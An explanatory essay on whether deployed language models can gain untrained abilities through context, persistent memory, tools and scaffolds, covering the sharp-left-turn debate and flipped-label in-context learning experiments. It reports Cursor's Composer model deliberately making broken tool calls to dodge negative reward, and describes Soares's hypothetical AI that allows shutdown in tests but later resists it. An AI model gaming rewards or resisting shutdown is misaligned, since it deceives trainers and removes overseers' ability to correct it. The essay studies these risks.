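# Can deployed AI gain abilities that training never shaped? In-context learning, memory, tools and scaffolds

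## How a deployed model can gain ability without retraining

Human beings owe most of their abilities to culture. People whose genes differ little from those of their ancestors tens of thousands of years ago can read, do calculus and fly aircraft, because each generation learns from the last far faster than natural selection can build new abilities or weed out harmful ones. Some writers on AI risk ask whether an AI system could outpace its training in a similar way after release, gaining abilities from what it reads, the notes it saves and the programs it runs, until it does things that nobody trained or tested. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, predicts a "sharp left turn", a moment when an AI's abilities generalise far beyond training but its alignment (roughly, its tendency to act as its developers intend) does not. Quintin Pope disagrees, arguing that humans outpaced natural selection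 for reasons peculiar to evolution. Part of the dispute is empirical and depends on what changes in an AI system after release.

### What training changes and what stays fixed

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It does a very long calculation that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

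Gradient training changes the weights in small steps. A program runs the model on an example, scores the output, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score, and nudges the weight that way. In symbols, θ ← θ + η∇S(θ), where θ is the list of weights, S is the score, ∇S gives the direction of improvement and η is a small step size. In pretraining, the score measures how well the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning scores what the model achieves, such as whether its code passes a test. Training feedback means the scores used in these steps, and a behaviour gets it only if the scoring covered that behaviour or something like it.

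A model's weights usually don't change after release. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) give the practical reasons in *Learning on the Job*: updating the weights takes training infrastructure, risks damaging what the model already knew, and requires new evaluation and safety checks every time. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change during the period under study.

Some deployed models are still retrained while in use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. This is still gradient training, and what Composer learns this way comes from those rewards.

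A frozen model can get better at a task because its output depends on its context as well as its weights. The context is the text and other input available to the model when it produces its next output. If the context includes a few worked examples of an unfamiliar notation, the model will often handle the next one correctly. This is called in-context learning, an improvement in performance that comes from information in the context, with no change to the weights. How the model uses that information also depends on its prior, which comes from training and is what the model predicts or tends to do before it processes the evidence in its context. For example, a model given a database table called "users" will probably treat each row as a different person until something contradicts that.

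### The agent loop

An agent is a model that acts over many steps. To do this, it needs software called a scaffold, or harness, which prompts and repeatedly calls the model, runs its tools and manages its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same steps would work for a company's agent that has to find out how many customers cancelled in March.

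The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the machine and the employee's question. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a program and the input to give it (here, a query to the customer database). The model cannot run the program itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again with the longer text. If the query failed, the prompt now includes the error message, which the model can use in its next attempt. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. This process of calling outside programs and reading what they return is called tool use.

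Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. The weights don't change between steps, and what the agent has "learned" about the database is just the text added to the conversation.

That text cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call. An agent can fill that window quickly, since it may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Tablan and colleagues cite measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction removed 60% of the facts in an agent's context and silently dropped some constraints on its behaviour.

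When a session ends, the model keeps no memory of it unless it has written notes for itself, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes one way to keep such notes. The model writes a call to create or edit a file in a memory folder, and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer controls. The database agent might save a line such as "status code 7 means cancelled". In a later session, the model lists the folder and opens the file, and the line enters the new context like any other tool result. Anthropic's system automatically instructs the model to check the folder before doing anything else, and warns it that "your context window might be reset at any moment".

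The note has left the model itself exactly as it was. If someone deletes the file, the gain disappears with it.

### Where a gain can sit

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time t as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, written as (p, m, T, g). A separate temporary state, X, includes information such as the conversation so far, which the agent typically loses when the task ends. Under the paper's definition, an agent improves itself only when it makes a lasting change to θ or Σ, so accumulating dialogue in X does not count. It is useful to consider the parts of the scaffold separately because they differ in how long a gain lasts and who can use it.

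| Place | What it holds | How long a gain lasts there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything the model can read at this step | Until the session ends or the scaffold shortens the text | This session only |
| Notes (persistent memory) | Information the system stores during use and can read in later sessions | Until someone edits or deletes it | Anyone from a single user to a whole organisation |
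| Retrieved documents | Existing files that the scaffold fetches into the context when they seem relevant (retrieval) | As long as the collection exists, though each fetched passage lasts only as long as the context | Any agent with permission to search the collection |
| Tools | Outside programs, including any that the model wrote itself | Until someone changes or removes the program | Any session whose scaffold offers the tool |
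| Scaffold code | The routine that decides what to prompt, run, check and repeat | Until the next version | Every session that runs the code benefits, though the model may never see it |

Notes vary in how widely they apply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores the notes that the model writes for itself on one machine and ties them to one project. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file at the start of a session. Instructions that people write can cover every user in an organisation. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents share, for instance one that the whole organisation can read but not change, alongside private stores for each user.

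Notes built up by one model can also help another model with different weights. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large, an open-weights model, the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up on a set of simulated banking requests. Mistral Large's success rate rose 22 percentage points above its own result without memory. When Claude Sonnet 5 used Mistral Large's notes, the rise was about 7 points. The models were tested on the same requests that the notes came from, so the notes provided something closer to knowledge of those particular cases than to general expertise.

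These developments have broadened the term "continual learning", which researchers once used to mean training a network on one task after another. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), that usage assumed that learning happened in a training stage, was stored in the weights and came from gradients, and none of these assumptions now holds in general. In the wider sense, continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during deployment, whether the system stores what it learns in text or in weights.

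### A trained skill and untrained content

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to take notes. Over thousands of practice tasks, the model scores higher when it writes down something useful and looks it up at the right time. The developer then deploys it at a company whose database has no documentation. Over some weeks, the model discovers that two tables with nearly the same name count different groups of customers, that one column has been wrong since a software change, and that cancelled accounts carry the code 7. It writes all this down and becomes much better at answering the company's questions.

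Training shaped the model's skill at taking and using notes, but it never scored the belief that code 7 means cancelled, because no such fact was in the training tasks. For every place in the table, training may likewise have shaped the skill of using a channel without ever scoring the particular thing the model acquires through it. Similarly, natural selection shaped the human capacity to learn a language but not the grammar of Portuguese.

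OpenAI runs an agent that comes close to the example. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe a system that answers employees' questions from some 70,000 datasets, many of them confusingly alike. The agent did not know how to pick out the users in a particular experiment, which required matching an exact string of text defined elsewhere in the company's code. Once that was in memory, it could filter correctly instead of guessing. On another question, about daily users of an image tool, the agent ran for over 22 minutes without memory and took 1 minute 22 seconds with it. The people who built the agent chose this one question as an illustration, so it does not show how much memory usually helps. Xu and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI had trained the underlying model to take notes.

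*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) provides some evidence that reinforcement learning can refine agents' skill at using the experience they retain.

The distinction is not clean, for two reasons. First, the content may be new only in its details. A model that has read about thousands of databases already has strong expectations about how they work, so learning the odd layout of one more is a small step. Second, content that received no training feedback may still be checked. OpenAI's data agent asks the user before it saves a correction, and Tablan and colleagues' banking agents wrote their notes only after learning whether they had succeeded. This feedback shaped the notes without changing the weights, so it was a check but not training feedback.

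### Three questions for each case

Reports of a deployed system gaining ability can mean very different things, so it helps to ask how large the gain was, whether later gains built on earlier ones, and whether training feedback had shaped the gain.

Size needs a comparison. The natural one is the stateless baseline, which is the same system with everything it learned on earlier tasks erased before each new task. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such learning, defines a normalised gain:

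ĝ = (r_stateful − r_stateless) / (r_max − r_stateless)

Here r_stateful is the average reward when the system keeps its experience, r_stateless is the average reward for the baseline, and r_max is the highest possible reward. The formula gives the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved. With corrections after each failure, Claude Sonnet 5 went from solving 24.8% of the banking requests to 39.7%, which is 1.6 times the baseline but about 20% of the possible improvement. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, presented each request four times, and the correction spelled out the right sequence of actions. The gain therefore partly reflects whether an agent can look up an answer it has already received.

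The measured gain also depends on what is counted and when. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) follows an agent through 174 questions about one database and compares it with its baseline over the last 40, on the grounds that the agent largely spends the early questions exploring and the savings often come later. The results on that task differed for accuracy, efficiency and cost, which a single gain figure would have hidden.

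Accumulation made culture so powerful, but an agent can gain a lot of ability without it. A hundred notes on a hundred unrelated quirks are useful, but they don't build on each other. Learning is cumulative when the tenth note makes it possible to discover the eleventh, as the hundreds of concepts a mathematician already knows help her learn the next one. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this kind of learning as current language models' weakest area. A mechanism for it exists even with fixed weights. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) points out that what an agent retrieves changes what it does, and so changes the experiences it can learn from next. How far that loop runs before it stalls has to be measured case by case.

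Training feedback has often shaped the skill but not the content. The worry that a system will gain abilities outside the influence of training is greatest when the content is a general method that makes the system more capable across many tasks, and least when it is a fact about one company's tables. Training feedback also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Composer's developers at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

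## The argument from human culture and its critics

### Soares: abilities that training did not supply

Soares described the sharp left turn in 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He guesses that some team will eventually build a system that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He thinks the system will probably reach that level without explicit training for its most skilled feats. His precedent is the Moon landing. Humans could build a Moon rocket without many generations of natural selection against bad rocket engineers, because the brains they already had were general enough.

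The other half of the argument is that alignment doesn't carry over as abilities grow. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well a creature spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. It produced apes that enjoyed food and sex, and for a long time those tastes served fitness well. When humans became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not start pursuing it, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Soares expects something similar from an AI that has learned to let its operators shut it down. The AI may allow shutdown in every test, then stop allowing it once it can work out that being shut down would keep it from achieving its aims.

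He thinks abilities generalise better than aims because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. A system that learns a little of this is drawn towards learning more, in what he calls an "attractor well". Its thinking could serve many different aims, and nothing comparable pulls it towards those its developers wanted. The argument doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their brains.

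In a second essay from July 2022, a response to other researchers' plans, Soares extends the argument to notes and tools. He imagines a defender of one plan saying that it relies on every step of gradient training making the system slightly more capable and slightly better behaved. Soares replies that he expects many of the gains "to come from elsewhere", much as a huge number of modern human abilities are in culture and textbooks rather than in genomes. Developers normally train against bad behaviour they find in a model, but he warns that this may not work, or may not work quickly, if the ability behind the behaviour never came from gradient training.

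He did not say where "elsewhere" was. Readers discussing the essay online later suggested that it could be a language model's context or a database, where the model can store knowledge, thinking strategies and code for later use. The model would then be learning without gradient descent. A system that learned this way could develop a harmful aim and act on it between two rounds of training. One reader asked whether such learning would create new sources of bad aims or only prevent the usual corrections from reaching existing ones. Soares's examples mostly support the second possibility.

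### Pope: culture as a way around death

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) instead attributes the enormous speed-up in human progress to culture, rather than to brains suddenly becoming much better at learning. An animal learns constantly throughout its life, but on Pope's account everything it learned is lost when it dies, and the next generation inherits only a slight shift in which genes are common. Learning within a lifetime was therefore a fast process inside the slow process of evolution, and its results were lost every generation until culture let humans keep some of them.

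Pope supports this with a short calculation. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds:

2 × 630 million ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Evolution makes one update in that time. Now suppose that only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into lasting culture:

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100,000

So culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

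Nearly all of these inputs are assumptions. Pope describes the two updates a second and the 20 years as conservative, and he picks 1 in 10,000 to show that even a tiny surviving share is enough. The calculation also counts a brain update as equal to an evolutionary one, though he thinks it is probably worth more. The result is proportional to the surviving share, so a share of 1 in 10 million would give a factor of about 120, and culture would lose its lead only at around 1 in a billion. The figure of 100,000 therefore means little in itself, but the conclusion that culture is much faster than genes would hold even if the inputs were very wrong.

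Pope argues that AI developers have no such store of wasted learning to draw on. They put most of their computing power into training one big model directly. Each new model starts from scratch, but it also uses far more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of the earlier work would not produce a comparable jump. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop and found little reason to make the inner one dominant. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later work removed almost all of that loop and got about the same performance.

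For AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it roughly billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process that created it.
3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer process.

In the human case, the inner learner is the brain. Its objective combines predicting what it will sense with seeking what feels rewarding, and doesn't include genetic fitness. Evolution doesn't stop people from learning things that won't lead to children. Pope compares a developer who copied this arrangement to a car maker that used landmines as hubcaps.

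He still thinks AI could advance very quickly, in either of two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or AIs could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities, for example by running biological experiments in a very fast cycle. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance. He also expects the gains to be less general, because people became so broadly capable by gathering knowledge in one field after another, and he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working. The second route worries him more, since an AI that keeps refining its own data could drift from human values through strange feedback loops. But he doubts that an AI could get far in a new field without collecting new data from it.

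The second route more closely resembles an agent keeping notes. But Pope means data that developers use to train a model, whereas an agent's notes can change what it does without any training.

### Objections from Mowshowitz and Kulveit

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected to all three conditions in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argued that an inner learner would behave the same whether or not anyone created it deliberately. He also argued that it wouldn't need billions of times more optimisation power if it were better at the things that matter, and that the outer process could supervise it and still fail to control it. These points show that an AI could escape its developers' control in ways unlike the human case. They are weaker objections to Pope's narrower claim, which concerned whether AI would repeat the human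 jump for the same reasons.

Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes look a lot like culture. AIs that improve AI training resemble people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that gather training data resemble adults preparing lessons for children. He adds that if humans are general because of the scaffolding that culture built around them, that is a reason to expect AIs to become more general too.

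Underneath this is a disagreement about probability. Let H be the human jump, and let G be the claim that general features of learning systems tend to cause such jumps. Bayes' rule gives the odds on G once we know that H happened:

P(G | H) / P(not G | H) = [P(H | G) / P(H | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)]

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope says Soares's argument needs P(H | not G) to be close to 0, which would make the human jump strong evidence for G. Pope puts this probability close to 1, because he thinks evolution's peculiar wastefulness made the jump almost certain with or without any general tendency. The first fraction on the right is then about 1, and learning that H happened barely changes the odds. Mowshowitz answers that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, and people had consciously worked to spread their genes, everyone would now worry less about AI, so what did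 happen must be some reason to worry more. This is sound as a rule of probability, but the size of the effect depends on how likely that slow history was, and on Pope's account it was hardly possible.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone knows enough to put P(H | not G) close to 1. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), he points out that animals already pass on information without genes, such as by teaching and imitation. If passing on what brains had learned were the only obstacle, it would be odd for evolution to have left so much to gain. He suggests that perhaps humans had plenty of capacity to pass things on but lacked some particular thing worth passing on. Kulveit imagines a world where a human ancestor can cast a spell by repeating exactly the right 128 bits. Progress there would be sudden, even though the ancestors could already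 pass on information. A commenter replied that without symbolic language, animals could pass on very little general knowledge, which would explain why their teaching and imitation led to so little.

Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, and he isn't defending Soares. But his objection weakens Pope's boldest claim, that forecasts of AI progress should ignore evolution altogether, because Pope made that claim conditional on understanding what caused the human jump. Kulveit's doubts are another reason to rely mostly on evidence from AI systems, as Pope recommends.

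### Do agents that keep notes meet Pope's conditions?

Read literally, the third condition covers an agent with fixed weights and a memory folder. Gradient training has stopped by the time the agent writes a note, so it cannot reinforce good notes or correct bad ones. Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that developers were already letting inner learners run this freely.

People can intervene, though, in ways that evolution could not. They can read the notes and delete them, or approve them before the agent saves them, as users of OpenAI's data agent do with corrections. A company can also resume gradient training during deployment, as Cursor does. Training can also shape how an agent takes notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, a method that trains an agent to split off subtasks and then replace the intermediate steps with a short summary, so it needs a context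 only a tenth as large.

People may not intervene in practice. A developer who never opens the memory folder has about as much control over the notes as evolution had over what people learned. Someone running a single agent can read every note, but a company whose agents write thousands of notes a day would need software or another model to do most of the checking.

Note-keeping agents fit the other two conditions less well. The trained model, not a separate learner with its own objective, decides what to write in the notes, so any values it got from training influence them too. Pope's second condition requires the inner learner to have vastly more optimisation power than the outer one, but what an agent learns in one session is tiny compared with what the model learned in training. By his standard, today's note-keeping agents are far from repeating the human case.

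Deployed models do share the feature that Pope's explanation depends on, which is that most of what is learned gets erased. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether it still knows it. It doesn't, and he takes this as a sign that AI systems learn very inefficiently compared with what is possible. Pope looked for wasted learning in how developers train models and found little. Much more is wasted in deployment, because a model may work out something useful in a session and lose it when the session ends. Persistent memory prevents this loss, much as culture let people's knowledge outlast them.

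How much ability this could add depends on what the lost sessions contained. Most of them probably contained little the model didn't already know, or facts that matter only to one user. If many contained general methods that would be useful in other sessions, Pope's own explanation of the human jump would give some reason to expect a smaller jump in AI.

### Byrnes: generation, selection and accumulation

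Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and neuroscience, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope has explained only part of what makes culture powerful. In his view, scientific progress, like evolution, needs three things: generation and transmission of new ideas, selection of the better ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which new ideas build on those that survived.

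On Byrnes's reading, Pope's case rests on the first of the three ingredients. Humans pass on a great many ideas and other animals pass on very few. Language models already resemble humans in this respect, so no comparable leap lies ahead. Byrnes replies that a system with only the first ingredient can keep up with human knowledge and add to it at the margin, as long as a person does the selecting and accumulating. Without that person, the system tends to fill up with nonsense. A system with all three ingredients could keep improving far beyond what people know.

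His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also got better the longer it trained. But AlphaZero had the rules of chess built in, so it could always find out who had won, while the mathematicians have to judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense.

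Byrnes therefore divides selection into two kinds. One uses outside evidence, such as an experiment, a software test or a program that checks proofs. The other uses internal judgement about whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what is already known. Evolution uses only outside evidence, mathematicians without proof checkers use only internal judgement, and most human research uses both. The database agent from the previous section could use either. If it guesses that code 7 means "cancelled", it could check its total against the finance department's figure, which is outside evidence. It could also use internal judgement and reject the guess as implausible, because it implies that most of the company's customers left in one week.

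This division matters for Pope's second route, in which AIs gather new data. Byrnes argues that counting an AI's new experiments would not measure its progress, because it takes good judgement to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret their results. He points out that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. An AI must also wait for outside evidence to arrive. A commenter on Pope's essay imagined an AI that needs one hour to design an experiment that would take a person a week, and whose experiments succeed 75% of the time, against the person's 50%. If each experiment then runs for three weeks, the AI gets only about twice as many successes per day as the person.

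Pope gave his own account of selection in reply to an earlier version of Byrnes's argument. He wrote that a system can teach itself if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It produces many outputs, trains on the best, and can improve until it reaches the limit of its ability to tell them apart. He allowed that this ability might also improve along the way. Pope and Byrnes therefore both think selection is necessary, and they disagree less than their essays suggest. Byrnes stresses that people's judgement keeps improving with practice, even in fields with no external check on whether they are right. He and Pope have not settled whether an AI's judgement can do the same.

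In early 2025, Byrnes claimed that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could often tell a good idea from a bad one, but had no good way to make that judgement last. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community can take it out of the next textbook. The models could accumulate knowledge only within a context window or during training. He considered the first far more limited than changing the weights, and the second partly tied to what people already know.

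Agents with persistent memory complicate this claim. Their notes outlast the context, so an agent that finds a mistake in them can correct it for every later session, much as an editor corrects a textbook. But the agent must read the notes back into its context to use them, and Byrnes doubts that this is enough.

In March 2026, in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argued that real understanding has to be in the weights. A person who spends weeks on a difficult subject changes while taking notes, and that change is why the notes make sense on rereading. A model with fixed weights has to interpret its notes again for every token it produces, in the limited number of steps that one pass through the network allows. Byrnes expects there to be too few steps when each new idea depends on several others that are also new, as in linear algebra for a model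 that has never met it.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that when a model writes down a clear explanation of something it has worked out, the next pass can start from there, so the limit on one pass doesn't limit the whole process. The commenter also argued that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit it, and to look for a better one when it hasn't understood. The commenter conceded that current models were bad at this, but added that an AI might not need to learn whole new subjects to automate AI research, because training has already given it most of the concepts. That last point matters for the argument about risk because, if it is right, an agent could become much more capable by combining familiar ideas in new ways, without the kind of learning that Byrnes thinks notes cannot support.

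Byrnes's three ingredients also suggest why alignment might fail to keep up. As people accumulated knowledge, they created options that did not exist when their instincts evolved, such as ice cream and video games. People can discover that a belief is false when plans based on it fail, but nothing corrects their aims in the same way. Pope and others answer that it is usually easier to know what people want than to know how to bring it about. Byrnes illustrates their point by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had absorbed such preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes replies that this works only if the preferences survive repeated changes in the AI's ideas and options, and he leans towards pessimism about that.

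His view on speed is closer to Pope's than to the most abrupt version of a sharp left turn. He expects the move to AIs with all three ingredients to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. A commenter on Pope's essay went further, arguing that failing to learn from experience is just one of many inefficiencies in current AI, and that there is no special reason for it to disappear all at once.

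### What the arguments predict

None of these writers made a precise forecast about agents with notes and tools, but their arguments imply different results. The table shows one interpretation of what each argument implies.

| | What context, notes and tools should add | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Eventually, large gains across many fields that no training feedback shaped | Very capable systems whose abilities all trace back to training |
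| Pope | Gradual gains, mostly in fields where the system has training or has gathered new data | A sudden, general gain with no new data or training behind it |
| Byrnes | Useful gains that level off when the work needs many new concepts that build on each other | A model with fixed weights that keeps building such concepts from its own notes |

*When Memories Get Good* (2026) makes a less dramatic forecast that fits all three rows. It predicts that better written memories and longer contexts will make continual learning "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027, with no theoretical breakthrough. Notes on unrelated facts could fulfil that prediction without any accumulation.

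For the same reason, the size of a gain is not enough to decide between the three. A scaffold that lets a model try ten solutions and test each one may raise its score a great deal, but this is generation plus selection by outside evidence, and nothing accumulates if the next task starts from zero. A long run of mathematical results, each using the last, would show accumulation. If a computer checked every proof, though, the results would be weaker evidence about whether the model's own judgement could have kept the work on course.

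Soares's prediction is the hardest to test because it concerns systems more capable than any that can be examined today. He acknowledged this in 2022, writing that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, since most of the warning he expects has already arrived. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance what those thresholds were. Small gains from memory and tools are therefore only weak evidence against his prediction, though a large and general gain would be strong evidence against Pope's view.

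## Classification with flipped labels: recognising a task or learning one

A few labelled examples in a prompt are about the simplest thing that a frozen model can learn from. They also allow a clean test, because an experimenter can change the labels and see whether the model's answers change with them. In this prompt, every label is the opposite of the usual one:

```
Review: A warm and very funny film.
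Sentiment: negative

Review: I walked out after an hour.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The best acting I have seen all year.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Dull from start to finish.
Sentiment:
```

A model that follows the examples will answer "positive". But a model might treat the prompt only as a sign that it should judge film reviews, and answer "negative", as it would have without any examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call it task recognition when a model identifies a familiar task and then relies on what training taught, and task learning when it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels from the examples. Telling the two apart requires examples with labels other than the correct ones.

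| Labels in the examples | Answers from task recognition alone | Answers from task learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Random | Correct | Close to guessing |
| Reversed | The original labels | The reversed labels |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | Close to guessing | The new labels |

If models could only recognise tasks, examples in a prompt would give them no abilities beyond those they gained in training. Anyone worried about untrained abilities would then have to identify another way for models to gain them.

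### Random labels and reversed labels

The dispute began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), in which Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and prompts normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When every label was wrong, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement from correct examples in three of four comparisons.

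The examples were still useful. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them. Min and colleagues concluded that the models got the connection between inputs and labels from somewhere other than the examples.

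Reversed labels test learning better than random ones because they give the model an alternative rule to learn. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples per class, reversed a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that followed fully reversed examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels more than three quarters of the time. Small models' scores hardly changed. Size did not fully explain the difference, since the original GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing.

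Wei and colleagues also tried "foo" and "bar" as labels. Large models lost little accuracy and small models lost a lot. The researchers then compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned models learned meaningless labels better, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. When all the labels in the examples were reversed, a model that followed them would score below chance, because accuracy was still measured against the usual labels. The plain PaLM models scored as low as 31%, but the tuned models never fell below chance. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new labels but less likely to abandon the usual meanings of familiar ones. Most models that people use today have had some training of this kind.

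### Measuring the two abilities separately

Pan and colleagues tested three families of models on 16 datasets with correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as numbers. They removed any description of the task from the prompts with abstract labels. Accuracy with random labels, which reflects only the ability to recognise the task, stayed roughly flat with larger models and more examples. Even a model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words.

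This is good evidence that large models can learn a new labelling, but the labelling is a small part of the task. A model that learns to write "foo" for a good review still uses its trained ability to tell good reviews from bad ones. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning might partly be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

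Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with both of the earlier groups. They tested LLaMA and Falcon models on nine datasets, using every number of examples that fit in the context, and recorded both each model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right label. Wherever a model did better than guessing when given correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. Accuracy can miss this, because a model whose probability for the right label drops from 95% to 60% still gives the same answer. Kossen and colleagues add that the harm grows with the number of examples and with model size, so tests with 16 examples per prompt and mostly small models would have missed much of it.

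They also had the models decide which of two co-authors of the paper had written a private message, a task that could not have been in the training data. Every LLaMA-2 model did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best. Training had never scored the models on telling these two people's messages apart, although they had presumably read plenty of text in which writing styles differ.

Models of all sizes learned reversed labels to some extent, including small models that should have ignored them according to Wei and colleagues. But the models stayed less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped closing well before the context was full. Explaining the reversal in words helped at first and then made no difference. When the labels were A and B, the models learned either assignment equally easily, which suggests that the obstacle was the trained meaning of "positive"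 and "negative", not learning a rule.

### Inferring a known task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that in-context learning is inference about which task the prompt contains. A document usually has a consistent hidden pattern, which they call a concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the pattern from the text so far. If a prompt then lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, the same inference leads the model to complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". For a simplified kind of artificial document, Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions approach the best possible as examples accumulate, as long as the right concept is distinct enough from the others.

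Bayes' rule describes this inference. Let S be the hypothesis that the labels have their standard meaning, F the hypothesis that someone has flipped them, and D the examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. Then:

log [P(F | D) / P(S | D)] = log [P(F) / P(S)] + Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, F) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, S)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds, which measure how strongly the model favours F after processing the examples. They equal the prior log-odds plus the evidence from each example.

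Suppose training has left the model with prior odds of a million to one against flipped labels, so the base-10 log-odds of F are −6, and that one label in ten is a mistake under either hypothesis. A flipped label then has probability 0.9 under F and 0.1 under S, so each one multiplies the odds of F by 9 and adds about 0.95 to the log-odds. Since 6 ÷ 0.95 is about 6.3, F becomes more likely than S at the seventh flipped label.

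| Flipped examples | Log-odds of F | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | −3.14 | 0.07% |
| 6 | −0.27 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 8 | 1.63 | 98% |

The prior seems unaffected by the first several examples, and then the evidence quickly outweighs it. Because the evidence multiplies with each example, a prior a million times stronger would only delay this until the thirteenth.

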